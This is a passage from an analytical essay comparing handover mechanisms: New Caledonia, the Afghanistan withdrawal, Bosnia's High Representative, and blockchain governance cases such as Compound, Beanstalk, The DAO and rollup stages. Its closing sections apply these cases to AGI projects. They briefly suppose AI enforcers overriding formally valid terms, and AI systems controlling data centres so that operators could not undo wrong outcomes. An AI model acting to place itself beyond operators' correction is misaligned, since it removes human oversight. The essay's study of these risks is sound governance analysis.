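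Prime Minister Lecornu had hoped for a deal on the territory's future by the end of the year. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reports from late November that the local parties instead chose not to resume talks before Macron's term ends in 2027. Moutchou said this would not mean standing still and proposed further changes to the organic law. She also told Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence member of the National Assembly, that she had no mandate to organise a break with France, according to DNC's *La ministre répond à Emmanuel Tjibaou*.

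The FLNKS has turned to the French presidential election and supports Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whose left-wing party wants independence on 1 January 2028, followed by an association with France if the people want one. DNC's *Présidentielle 2027* predicts that the election will become a kind of referendum on independence in the territory. Voters across mainland France can take part, as can everyone on New Caledonia's general roll, including the recent arrivals whom the accord excluded from the independence votes.

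### Whether the default worked

The default in section 5 prevented a collapse. After the third vote, New Caledonia kept its Congress, its government and the powers it had received. In 1998 the parties had feared that the institutions of 1988 would disappear at the same time as a divisive vote, but their successors never faced that danger. Cyprus had no comparable default, and its government had to improvise a top court in the middle of a conflict.

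Leaving the existing rules in force was a poor way to reach a new settlement, because each side could prefer them to the other side's proposals, and for years each did. Independence parties kept the frozen electoral roll and the guarantee against losing powers, while loyalists kept French sovereignty and three referendum votes against independence. Delay did little harm to either side until May 2024. The people it harmed most steadily, those excluded from voting in provincial elections, were not represented as a group at the talks.

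The default also preserved too much. The drafters could have kept the institutions and transferred powers while scheduling changes to the more contentious terms, for example by admitting people born in the territory to the roll once the third vote was over. The roll would have opened under terms the FLNKS had signed. That might not have prevented violence, since the argument in 2024 was also about the 2021 vote and independence. But Parliament would not have had to choose between leaving the exclusions in place and removing one side's protection without its consent.

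A further vote on the same question might not help much either. At the end of 2025, researchers asked 1,206 residents to place themselves on a scale from full attachment to France to independence. About 44% chose a position in the middle, DNC's *Qui représente les Calédoniens de l'entre-deux ?* reports. Of this group, 40% did not know how they would have voted on Bougival, and 80% felt close to no party. The three votes had offered them only yes or no, and section 5 left it to the parties to look for anything in between.

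## Afghanistan and Bosnia: handing over by date and by condition

France held New Caledonia's third referendum in 2021 on the date it had chosen, although many independence supporters stayed away. The United States postponed its withdrawal from Afghanistan that year by four months, but the Afghan government still fell before the last American soldiers left. The government could not yet defend itself, and the withdrawal agreement did not require that it could before the soldiers left. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, foreign governments set conditions instead of a date. In 2008 they promised to close the office that supervises the country once it met those conditions, but the office is still open.

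### What the Doha Agreement fixed

On 29 February 2020 the United States signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar, with the Taliban, the Islamist movement it had driven from power in 2001 and fought ever since. In *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, Craft (2020) asked for the text to go to the UN Security Council. The version in ReliefWeb's *Agreement for Bringing Peace to Afghanistan* (2020) has four parts: guarantees against terrorism, a timeline for withdrawing foreign forces, talks among Afghans, and a ceasefire.

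The United States promised to withdraw all foreign forces within fourteen months, by about 1 May 2021, along with private security contractors, trainers, advisers and "supporting services personnel". It would cut its own troops to 8,600 and leave five bases in the first 135 days, then remove everyone else in the remaining nine and a half months.

Up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners and up to 1,000 prisoners held by the Taliban were to go free by 10 March 2020, the day the Afghan talks were due to open. The two sides would then aim to release the rest within three months. The United States also promised to review its sanctions on Taliban members, aiming to lift them by late August.

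In return, the Taliban promised to stop anyone, including al-Qaeda, from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. They agreed not to host such groups, let them recruit, train or raise money, or give their members passports. The published text did not forbid attacks on the Afghan army, and it left a lasting ceasefire to be discussed in the Afghan talks. The second stage of the withdrawal depended on the Taliban's "commitment and action" on their obligations, but the text did not say who would judge whether they had complied.

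The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement, although it held the 5,000 prisoners and would have to fight the Taliban alone. The *Joint Declaration between the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan and the United States* (PA-X, 2020), issued the same day, committed the government only to discussing whether a large release of prisoners was feasible. President Ashraf Ghani said the next day that he had not promised to free 5,000 prisoners. The releases continued until September, and the talks opened on 12 September, six months late. The delay used up almost half of the fourteen months allowed for the withdrawal, and the agreement did not extend the deadline to make up for it.

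### How the date moved

About 13,000 American troops were in Afghanistan when the agreement was signed. The number fell to 8,600 by June 2020, ahead of schedule, then to 4,500 in the autumn and 2,500 in January 2021. President Donald Trump's administration made the later cuts while the talks were making no progress and the Taliban were attacking Afghan forces heavily.

President Joe Biden took office that month, about a hundred days before the 1 May deadline. In February the Afghanistan Study Group, a panel Congress had set up, advised him to keep troops there past that date and tie their withdrawal to progress in the talks. He announced on 14 April that the troops would start leaving on 1 May and finish by 11 September. In July he brought the end date forward to 31 August.

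The Taliban called the delay a breach, but no court or third party could hold the United States to the original date. The Taliban began a large offensive in rural districts in May, and the Americans left Bagram, their main air base, at the start of July. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August. Taliban fighters entered Kabul on 15 August, Ghani fled, and the last American aircraft took off on 30 August.

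The withdrawal date in the Doha agreement was never locked in. Trump cut troops faster than the agreement required, and Biden finished the withdrawal later than it allowed. The Taliban could punish a delay only by attacking American troops again. An AI system enforcing the fourteen-month deadline would have removed American forces four months sooner, and there is little reason to think that would have helped the Afghan government. The system would also have had to decide whether the Taliban had kept their side of the agreement. UN monitors reported in 2020 that the Taliban's ties with al-Qaeda remained close, which might have justified stopping the withdrawal.

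### Why the Afghan forces collapsed

In 2008 Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to oversee spending on rebuilding the country. SIGAR's interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), and its final report, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), examined a force on which the United States had spent nearly $90 billion, aiming to build an army and police that could sustain themselves. According to the interim report, as quoted by VOA, the most important single cause of the collapse was the decision by two presidents to withdraw soldiers and contractors while Afghan forces "remained unable to sustain themselves".

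On paper the force had about 300,000 members. Many were what Task & Purpose calls "ghost soldiers", names on the payroll that let commanders pocket the salaries. Nobody knows how many there were. The former finance minister, Khalid Payenda, told the BBC after the collapse that most of the 300,000 had not existed. He had left office days before Kabul fell and had reason to blame others, but if he was even roughly right, the government lacked its supposed numerical advantage over the Taliban. American and Afghan planners also could not tell how many men would defend a given town.

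Afghan soldiers had relied on American aircraft. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, according to SIGAR, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the Doha signing. The Afghan air force could not replace this support. Contractors did most of the maintenance on its aircraft, and American advisers warned in early 2021 that without them none of its aircraft types would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. The advisers did not expect the air force to sustain itself before 2030. The Doha agreement required support staff to leave too, so the contractors left with the troops. Without aircraft, the army struggled to resupply remote posts or evacuate the wounded.

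Corruption weakened the ground forces in similar ways. Officers and officials stole fuel, food and ammunition, and some police went unpaid for months. Ghani kept replacing commanders, including during the Taliban's final offensive, and often chose the new ones for their loyalty.

Biden said on 16 August that the Afghan military had collapsed, "sometimes without trying to fight". That was true of some units, but others fought until they ran out of ammunition, and the army had lost tens of thousands of men over the war. SIGAR found that soldiers had seen the American presence as protection against large defeats and as a guarantee that their government would pay them. Many felt abandoned after the Doha agreement. Taliban commanders used the agreement to persuade isolated garrisons that the war was decided, and offered them safe passage if they surrendered.

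The Afghan government had not prepared for the date either. Sopko and Young (2023), in *The Factors Leading to the Collapse of the Afghan Government*, told a German parliamentary inquiry that Afghan leaders had not believed the United States would leave. An earlier change of plan gave them some reason to doubt the new date. In 2014 President Barack Obama had planned to withdraw nearly all troops by the end of 2016, but he then kept more than 8,000 there.

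SOF News' *SIGAR Report*, a summary of SIGAR's final report, notes that the withdrawal sped up a collapse whose causes went back many years. The United States had built an Afghan army modelled on its own, with equipment that Afghans could not maintain, and American troops had stepped in whenever it struggled. That made the Afghan army look more capable than it was and gave it less practice at managing alone. SIGAR relied heavily on interviews with former American and Afghan officials, who had their own reputations to protect, so its ranking of the causes is less reliable than its evidence on air strikes or aircraft maintenance.

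### The case for leaving anyway

The United States had already tried waiting for the right conditions. In 2017 Trump announced that conditions on the ground, rather than timetables, would guide American strategy. By April 2021 American forces had been in Afghanistan for almost twenty years, and Afghan forces still could not fight without them. Biden argued that the United States could not keep extending its stay in the hope of creating ideal conditions for withdrawal. Based on the estimate for the air force alone, waiting until Afghan forces were ready would have taken at least nine more years.

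Supporters of a longer stay replied that 2,500 troops and their contractors were enough to keep the government standing at modest cost. No American had died in combat there since the agreement. But the Taliban had stopped attacking Americans because the troops were leaving, and had threatened to start again if they stayed past 1 May. Biden might then have had to send more troops. Nobody can say how many, or whether a few more years of support would have produced a better army than the previous twenty had.

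The decision to leave is therefore easier to defend than the way the United States left. In Doha, the United States could have negotiated to keep aircraft mechanics in Afghanistan, or it could have paid for maintenance elsewhere well before the troops withdrew. It could also have made the Taliban's attacks on Afghan forces a reason to pause the withdrawal. The conditions it did set concerned threats to the United States, so the Taliban could have met them all and still overthrown the Afghan government. Afghans suffered most of the harm, including the girls whom the Taliban soon shut out of secondary school, and their government had no power to amend the schedule.

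### Bosnia's foreign supervisor

The Dayton Agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995. It left a weak central state with two largely self-governing parts, called entities: Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, where most are Bosniaks or Croats. An annex to the agreement created a High Representative, an international official who oversees the civilian side of the peace. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations, directs the Office of the High Representative (OHR) through a smaller Steering Board.

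At first the High Representative could do little when local politicians refused to cooperate. In December 1997 the council met in Bonn and asked him to remove officials who violated the agreement and to impose laws when parliaments failed to pass them, according to the OHR. His successors used these "Bonn powers" often. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb politicians and officials in one day. There was no ordinary appeal against such decisions.

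The governments first tried to end this arrangement by date. Before the 2006 elections, an OHR press statement discussed closing the office "by the middle of next year". Relations between the Bosnian parties worsened after the elections, and the governments postponed the closure to June 2008. In February 2008 they replaced the date with the conditions now called the 5+2 agenda. The OHR lists five objectives that the Bosnian authorities must meet and two further conditions. Information on the status of each comes mostly from the OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), published in May, and from Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN*, which covers the next report, from October.

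| Required since February 2008 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Divide state property between the levels of government | No law; Serb and Croat parties rejected a bill proposed in November 2025 |
| Settle who owns military property | Open, along with the wider property dispute |
| Complete the arbitration award that made the Brčko area a separate district | Mostly positive, though Republika Srpska is trying to open an office there |
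| Make state finances sustainable | Parliament passed the 2026 budget almost eight months late |
| Entrench the rule of law | New laws on the courts and on judicial appointments have stalled |
| Sign an association agreement with the European Union | Done in June 2008 |
| Receive a positive assessment from the Steering Board, based on full compliance with Dayton | Not given |

### Closure at the end of 2026

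Christian Schmidt, a German politician who had been High Representative for almost five years, announced in May 2026 that he would leave. *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH* (Karadza, 2026) reports that he had hoped to end his term with the agenda complete and the office closed. His American deputy, Louis Crishock, took over as acting High Representative on 1 July. The Steering Board missed its own 14 July deadline for agreeing on a permanent successor. Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu* reports that the European members turned down an Italian diplomat proposed by the United States and Italy, and that Washington would not support the French candidate backed by France and Germany. After the board met in early December, Crishock said consultations were continuing and called on Bosnia's newly elected leaders to make progress on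 the 5+2 agenda, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*.

The governments behind the office disagree about how long it should last. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina’s future cannot be held hostage by divisive politics*, Kariuki (2026), Britain's representative at the UN, called the High Representative essential until the conditions are met. Mondo's *SB UN o BiH* reports that at the Security Council in October, the American and Russian delegates both called for local leaders to take more responsibility. Russia's embassy goes further, arguing that closing the office soon would push Bosnian parties to look harder for compromises, according to Federalna's *Ambasada Rusije u BiH* (2026). Russia froze its part in the Steering Board in 2021 and maintains that there is currently no High Representative.

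### How a readiness test can reward obstruction

The dispute over state property is the clearest example of why the test has not ended. Bosnia's Constitutional Court has ruled that dividing the forests, land and buildings that belonged to the former Yugoslav republic requires a national law. In 2005 the High Representative banned the sale or transfer of this property until such a law existed. The Federation wants a settlement and tries to obey the ban, so its towns lose investment and cannot issue some building permits. Republika Srpska, which is preventing a settlement, rejects the court's rulings and openly ignores the ban, so it suffers less from the delay.

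Its leaders can also keep preventing one. The upper house of the national parliament can meet only if a majority of the members from each of the three main peoples attends, so one group can stop any law the agenda requires by staying away. Cyprus had a similar problem with separate majorities for tax laws. Republika Srpska has also blocked adjustments to the sharing of indirect taxes for about three years, which by October had cost the Federation more than 150 million convertible marks (over €75 million).

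Milorad Dodik, the dominant politician in Republika Srpska, has long demanded the office's closure. Patria (2018) quotes Adnan Huskic, a professor of international relations, as saying that if any one person was the reason the office remained, it was Dodik. Security Council Report (2026) notes that in February 2025, after Dodik refused to carry out the High Representative's decisions, a court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. Dodik can gain from delay in completing the 5+2 agenda even if he loses on it, because while it remains unfinished he can campaign against foreign rule and the state stays weak. If the foreign governments tire and leave without a property law, Republika Srpska keeps the property it holds.

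The office may also make deadlock easier for everyone else to bear. When parties withheld the national budget, Schmidt's June 2022 decision kept temporary funding going to state institutions. This protected public services but also eased the pressure on politicians to agree. Mayors in the Federation and others now ask the High Representative to use his powers to unblock investments. If he imposed a property law, he would remove an obstacle to closing the office but add to the evidence that Bosnia could not govern itself.

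Critics in Republika Srpska conclude that the supervision causes the dependence it is meant to end. SRNA, the entity's news agency, reports that a conference in Banja Luka called for closing the office and returning responsibility to domestic institutions. Schmidt told the Security Council in May that local ownership "cannot mean institutional neglect", according to UN Press. He had reason to worry, because Republika Srpska's assembly passed laws in 2025 that challenged the national constitutional order and annulled them only that October. Nobody has tested whether closure would lead to compromise or to an attempt at secession, and the attempt would be much harder to undo.

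The conditions have also grown. In 2008 the rule-of-law objective listed three measures: a strategy for war crimes cases, a law on foreigners and asylum, and a plan for reforming the justice system. Bosnia adopted all three that year. The May 2026 report assesses the same objective by new laws on the courts, vacancies on the Constitutional Court and the number of corruption cases. These are more serious tests of the rule of law, but Bosnia can't finish meeting the conditions if new ones keep being added.

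The last condition, a positive assessment, sets no specific requirement beyond compliance with Dayton, and the Steering Board decides whether Bosnia has met it. The BiH Dayton Project, an advocacy site hostile to the office, objects that the High Representative chairs the board that judges whether his own office may close. The objection is fair even if he has acted in good faith. The office costs its funders only about €6 million a year, so they have little financial reason to reach a decision, whereas each extra year in Afghanistan cost the United States billions of dollars and risked soldiers' lives.

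### What each trigger would need from the other

A handover date needs some link to the recipient's readiness, but the holder does not need a general power to wait. Drafters could fix the date and let readiness decide the order of transfer, so that the holder gives up command first and withdraws technical support last. Under this rule, American troops could have left Afghanistan on a fixed day while mechanics stayed for a set period. The Afghan government would have had to be a party to the agreement, since it would have known better than the Taliban which services it could not replace.

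The terms could also allow one or two extensions of fixed length. To prevent abuse, someone other than the holder should decide whether to grant them, and the terms should state what the recipient must do in the extra time. Even a limited extension gives opponents more time to attack and may lead the recipient to expect the final date to move too.

A condition needs a final date, or at least a date after which those who want to keep the power must justify keeping it. The Steering Board could have agreed in 2008 that the Bonn powers would lapse after ten years unless most of its members voted to keep them, with a fresh vote every year. Once the parties sign the list of conditions, any additions should require the recipient's consent. Meeting each objective could end part of the holder's power, as the Allies had returned powers to West Germany in stages. If the High Representative had lost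 the power to dismiss officials once the rule-of-law objective was met, Bosnian politicians would have had something to gain before they finished the whole list.

No single party should be able to prevent the conditions for a handover from being met. In Bosnia, the drafters could have measured what the national institutions did within their own powers, and excluded results that one entity could block. But some of the most important results, such as a shared law on property, require agreement. For these, the terms could set a default, such as a provisional division of property that applies until parliament passes a better one. The obstructing side would then have something to lose by waiting.

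A temporary AI project could face a worse version of the Bosnian problem. Its leaders might promise to hand over control once a new international body was competent to use it, while they controlled that body's budget, training and access to the models. They could keep the body unready by neglecting it. Having someone else judge readiness, such as an expert panel, would help prevent a biased verdict, but it would not supply the engineers the body needed.

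A final date also lets opponents wait for the handover, which conditions were meant to prevent. Dodik could have done so if he had known that the office would close in 2018 whatever happened. In October 2026 Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, proposed appointing a last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). Any such plan has to state what happens if the task isn't done by the deadline. If the office stays open, its closure still depends on a condition, and if it closes, those who blocked the task have succeeded.

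## Blockchain contracts that hand over control automatically

Bosnia's foreign supervisors decide for themselves whether the conditions for their departure are met. Some programmers have tried to set up handovers so that nobody makes that kind of decision. They write the terms into a program on a blockchain, and computers carry them out even if the programmers change their minds. These programs hold large sums of other people's money, so their mistakes have been public and easy to count.

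### How a program can hold power

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it. On Ethereum, one of the largest, the ledger also stores programs called smart contracts. The engineer Haseeb Qureshi explains that a developer publishes one by paying a small fee in ether, Ethereum's currency, and other people run it by sending it instructions. A contract can hold money and pay it out under fixed conditions. Nobody can alter a published contract unless its author included a way to do so.

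Financial contracts often include a way to change their code, because software needs repairs. At first the company that wrote the code usually controls the changes. Some companies then hand that control to their users by issuing governance tokens, which anyone can buy or sell and which carry votes on proposed changes. An approved change often has to wait in a time lock, a contract that delays it for a fixed period. During that period users can read the change and withdraw their money if they dislike it.

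### Compound's seven-day wait

Compound is a lending service that pays its users rewards in its own governance token, COMP. Compound Labs, the company that wrote it, gave up control by requiring every change to go through review, a token vote and a time lock. Blockworks explains that this ended the company's leading role and prevented anyone from rushing malicious code through.

At the end of September 2021, an approved update changed how Compound shared out the rewards. Its main author, known as TylerEther, had told voters that the new code had run on a test network for nearly a month and that Compound Labs had helped review it. Once live, the code paid some users far more than it owed them, reportedly almost $30 million in a single transaction. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the payments, according to NewsBTC.

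Any repair had to go through the same process as the faulty update, which took at least seven days. The first estimate put about 280,000 tokens at risk. Then somebody used a public function that refilled the contract, and Leshner raised the figure to 490,000 tokens, worth about $161.7 million, according to ForkLog. The quickest proposal would have suspended rewards for everyone, which would have harmed other services built on Compound. Its backers cancelled it in favour of a narrower repair, which passed unanimously, by Compound's own count, and took effect on 8 October.

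The fault stayed in the program for more than a week, although nobody had voted to keep it. The time lock worked as designed. It had no way to distinguish an urgent repair from a hostile change, and its designers had chosen to delay both.

Compound's users then argued about whether to add an emergency power. Tally, a service for token voting, described two options. Compound could follow its competitor Aave and let a small group bypass the normal process, which would fix faults quickly but give that group some of the power the company had given up. Or it could create a faster vote, with a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. This would avoid giving power to a new group, but it would rely on a large majority of votes representing a large number of users.

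### Buying a majority at Beanstalk

Beanstalk, a project that issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar, had a fast vote of this kind. People who deposited money received votes, and more than two thirds of the votes could enact a proposal after 24 hours.

In April 2022 an attacker deposited enough tokens to submit a proposal that would transfer the project's assets to the attacker. A day later the attacker took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the network cancels the whole transaction, so lenders require no collateral and will lend very large sums. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the loan included $350 million in one currency. The attacker deposited the borrowed money, gained more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the contract and repaid the loan.

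*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets. CertiK gives a total loss of about $182 million, which probably includes Beanstalk's own tokens. An outside firm, Omniscia, had audited the project once but said afterwards that the code in use differed from the code it had checked. The developers disputed this, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

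The program had followed its terms exactly. Those terms defined the recipient as whoever held enough votes at the moment of counting, and the Beanstalk attacker used borrowed money to buy enough votes for a few seconds. The company in the invented example of the six governments, by contrast, needed months to capture the Council.

One remedy is to count only the votes that people held before the proposal was published. A flash loan would then be useless because it is too short, but a patient buyer could still collect tokens openly over several months. The same weakness would affect an AI project that handed control to a body whose seats or shares can be sold, so its drafters would have to restrict who may hold a vote and for how long.

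It's hard to choose a delay that suits both kinds of emergency. Compound could have stopped its losses sooner with Beanstalk's 24-hour route, but a seven-day wait like Compound's would have given Beanstalk's users six more days to notice the proposal and withdraw their money.

### The DAO's rescue from outside

Compound and Beanstalk could change their own code, but The DAO, an investment fund run by token votes, had to rely on people outside it. In 2016 it raised about 12.7 million ether, then worth some $150 million, from 11,000 investors. This was about 14% of all the ether in existence, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*.

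Investors could leave by moving their share into a smaller "child" fund. The contract paid out the share before it updated the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program to withdraw the same share repeatedly before the update, taking 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund. WithSecure (2016) reports that one of the fund's creators had recently published a post saying that a similar bug elsewhere did not put The DAO at risk.

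The stolen ether went into a child fund, whose rules prevented anyone from withdrawing it for 28 days. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, reassured users the same day that the attacker could not yet take the money (Buterin, 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*). The delay gave people outside the contract time to act.

Volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood used the same flaw to move ether out of the attacker's reach, with partial success, according to Fortune (2016). Developers also prepared a software update that would freeze the stolen ether, and one of them asked the community for its views in *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016). The developers dropped the plan after researchers found that it would expose the network to a new kind of attack.

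The remaining choice was a hard fork, a change to the network's own rules that splits the ledger in two if some computers refuse it. The Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) said that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body, including the foundation, could make the decision. An informal poll counted one vote per unit of ether. According to OpenSea, holders of 3.96 million ether supported the fork and holders of 0.57 million opposed it. Together, these voters held about a twentieth of all ether.

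On 20 July the new rules moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' contracts into one from which investors could reclaim their money, and changed nothing else in the ledger. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, the operators whose computers added new entries to the ledger, followed the change. A minority refused to update because they believed that the code was the agreement and the attacker had only used it as written. They kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's ether remained untouched. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned some on both networks.

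The judges in Cyprus had presented necessity as an exception already contained in the constitution, whereas Ethereum's majority overrode The DAO's code without claiming that the code allowed it. Those who disagreed were free to keep a version of Ethereum without that change.

### Parity's frozen wallets

A second group of victims soon asked for the same kind of help. Parity Technologies had written a digital wallet that needed several people's approval before money could leave it. To save fees, every wallet relied on one shared contract for its main functions. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 found that this contract had no owner, registered as its owner and deleted it. According to Parity's report, quoted by Sophos, this left 513,774 ether stuck in 587 wallets. Fortune (2017) reported early estimates of the ether's value ranging from $150 million to $280 million.

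According to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, a user had recommended in August that Parity claim ownership of the shared contract. Parity treated this as an improvement to make in some later update. Wallet owners could not connect their wallets to a replacement contract, so only a change to Ethereum itself could release the money.

In December Parity proposed four versions of such a change, all of which would have let people revive a deleted contract by publishing new code in its place. Hacking Distributed (2017) urged caution about reviving contracts. Under a general rule of this kind, a contract that users had checked and trusted might come back with different code. Ethereum's users never agreed on a rescue, and the money stayed frozen.

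Several differences probably explain why The DAO's investors got their money back and Parity's users did not. The DAO held about 14% of all ether and the frozen wallets about half a percent, so the Parity loss affected far fewer people. In 2016 there was also a thief to stop, and the 28-day delay forced a decision. By 2017 people had already seen the network split once. These differences have little to do with which victims deserved help more. Drafters who leave repairs to an outside rescue should expect small groups to fare worse.

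### Taking off the training wheels

Ethereum's developers have since worked out a gradual way to hand control of rollups from people to code. Rollups are separate networks that process transactions cheaply and then record the results on Ethereum. A rollup regularly posts a short summary of everyone's balances, and a proof system rejects false summaries. Some rollups give challengers a fixed time to prove a summary false, while others require the operator to supply a mathematical proof that it is correct.

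New rollups often keep a group of people who can overrule the proof system in case it has bugs. In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, Buterin (2022) compared such powers to training wheels and proposed three stages for removing them. He feared that companies would otherwise keep quiet about how much control they still had, but he insisted that they give up that control only when they were ready.

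L2BEAT, a group that tracks these networks, refined the stages in 2023 and now assigns one to each rollup. The table follows L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the code | The operators | At least 75% of a security council | The council, but only for a bug the system itself detects |
| Time to leave before a change | None required | 7 days, unless the council makes the change | 30 days, unless the change fixes a detected bug |
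| Who can challenge a false summary | At least five outsiders | At least five outsiders | Anyone |

The security council must have at least eight members, preferably from different companies and countries. L2BEAT counts several members from one organisation as one member, and the public must know the members' names or pseudonyms. Buterin had also required that enough members come from outside the company running the rollup to block any council decision. Users who dislike a change can withdraw their money before it happens, during a period called the exit window.

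Stage 2 still allows emergency action, but only in response to a fact that everyone can check. For example, a rollup could run two proof systems written by different teams and let the council step in only when they disagree. It could also let the council act if a proof system accepts two contradictory summaries, or accepts none for a week.

These triggers cannot catch every fault. In the discussion of Buterin's proposal, one participant asked what would happen if an attacker found a bug that could drain a rollup within days, while repairs had to wait 30 days. The reply was "Then we're screwed, and that is a risk that we have to take". A majority with the power to make quick repairs could also use that power to steal.

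### When people are safer than code

Stage 2 puts the code in control, but this does not guarantee that users are safe. L2BEAT warns that a team can easily launch a "very unsafe" project at Stage 2, and points to Buterin's calculation of when each stage is best. A simplified version of it shows what the choice of stage depends on.

Suppose a council has eight members, six of whom must agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt or hacked. The chance that at least six are compromised, and can steal the money, is about 1 in 43,000. The chance that at least three are compromised, and can stop the council from repairing a bug, is about 4%. At Stage 1, users lose money if six members are compromised, or if a serious bug appears while the council is blocked. At Stage 2, assume that the system does not detect serious bugs, so any such bug loses users money. On these numbers, Stage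 2 is safer only if the chance of a serious bug is below about 1 in 41,000, which very few developers could guarantee.

The answer changes a lot if the members can fail together, for example because one court orders all of them to act. If the chance of this is 1%, Stage 2 becomes safer once the chance of a serious bug falls to about 1%. The members' independence therefore matters more than their number. L2BEAT tries to measure independence by counting colleagues as one member.

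Emergency powers have already proved useful. OP Mainnet, a large rollup, switched on its proof system in June 2024. Two months later, after bugs turned up, the foundation behind the network turned the system off and went back to approving summaries itself, according to L2BEAT's *Stages update*. A council could still reverse a false summary if ten of its thirteen members agreed. If the network had gone directly to Stage 2, nobody could have intervened unless the code had detected the bugs.

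### How far the handover has got

In September 2024 none of the leading rollups had reached Stage 2 (CoinDesk, 2024). L2BEAT then tightened its definition of a rollup. According to Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest*, only 26 of 136 projects still qualified in August 2025, and eight of those had reached Stage 1. BlockEden.xyz's forum post *Only 2 Out of 50+ L2s Hit Stage 2 Decentralization* counted two at Stage 2 in early 2026 and quoted Buterin as saying that progress had been "far slower and more difficult than originally expected".

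In mid-2026, the largest systems had still not reached Stage 2, the last stage. In late May, growthepie, a site that publishes data on these networks, found very few that had. The Ethereum Foundation still rated the two biggest, Base and Arbitrum One, as "maturing". L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026) reports that in July Arbitrum's token holders backed a plan to lengthen council terms from one year to two, while Optimism's approved a budget for their council until June 2027. These decisions don't rule out Stage 2, which allows a council with narrow powers, but neither group seems to expect to do without a council soon.

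As in Bosnia, the conditions have no final date, and they have become stricter. One proposal, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, would require a Stage 1 rollup to keep working without its council as long as there were no bugs, and would send some rollups back to Stage 0. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a post on the forum of the rollup Starknet, objected that this test belonged in Stage 2. L2BEAT at least publishes each change to its rules, and it gave projects six months to meet an earlier one. It is also independent of the operators, unlike the board that judges Bosnia's progress. But it can only publish a rating, and operators who stay at Stage 1 lose only reputation.

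There are also good reasons to wait. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a report written when the network held over $14 billion, advised keeping the council's power to act in emergencies and rejected limiting the council to a veto. With that much money at risk, a hidden bug could harm users far more than trusting the council for a few more years would. But the operators would make the same argument if they simply wanted to keep control.

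### What an AI enforcer would do differently

The programs carried out terms that their users no longer wanted, which is also the main danger of AI enforcement. Unlike an AI system, though, a smart contract cannot consider what a term is for. An AI system that had been told the purpose of Compound's rewards could have recognised the overpayment as a mistake and stopped it within minutes. One guarding Beanstalk's money might have refused to count the borrowed votes.

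To do either, the system would need the authority to set aside a term or a vote that was formally valid. Whoever could influence its judgment would hold some of the power the contract was meant to give away, much as Germany's constitutional judges hold some power when they interpret the eternity clause. Anyone with the skill could read Compound's code before it ran and might have found the fault, but nobody can yet read an AI system's future interpretations in advance.

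The two kinds of enforcement have already begun to merge. L2BEAT's update for July 2026 describes Internet Court, an open protocol that relies on GenLayer, a system in which several AI systems together settle disputes over contracts written in ordinary language. The project is meant for payments between AI agents, where a wrong ruling would usually cost the parties some money, but a refund could not correct a wrong ruling about who controls an AGI project.

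Rollups can move to Stage 2 because a mathematical proof can show whether a summary of balances is correct. No similar proof exists for a trigger such as "the recipient is ready to govern". Drafters could still borrow the idea of two independent checks by having different teams build two AI systems to judge the trigger, with a human council deciding only if the systems disagree. *AGI and Lock-in* proposed using copies of one system, but copies would share any error in the original. Two separately built systems would share fewer errors, though they might still share some if both teams trained them on similar data.

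Ethereum's safeguards also depend on people being able to leave. An exit window protects users by letting them withdraw their money, but a country's citizens cannot escape the effects of an AGI project on its territory or one that threatens it from abroad. When Ethereum's users disagreed about The DAO, each side took a full copy of the ledger. Two rival groups that each took a copy of an AGI project's most powerful models might be more dangerous than a single group with them.

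People could still recover the 3.6 million ether the attacker took, because the owners of the computers that enforced the contract could install different software. If AI systems controlled the data centres and the terms turned out to be wrong, the operators might be unable to do the same.

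## Handover clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have written handover terms into ordinary contracts and company charters, which lawyers can redraft and courts can enforce. OpenAI agreed that Microsoft, its largest investor, could lose rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. In April 2026 the two companies replaced that clause with fixed dates. Anthropic promised a group of outside trustees the power to choose a growing number of its directors. Directors chosen by the trustees became a majority of the board in April 2026, but lost that majority in May when one of them resigned.

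### Who could declare AGI

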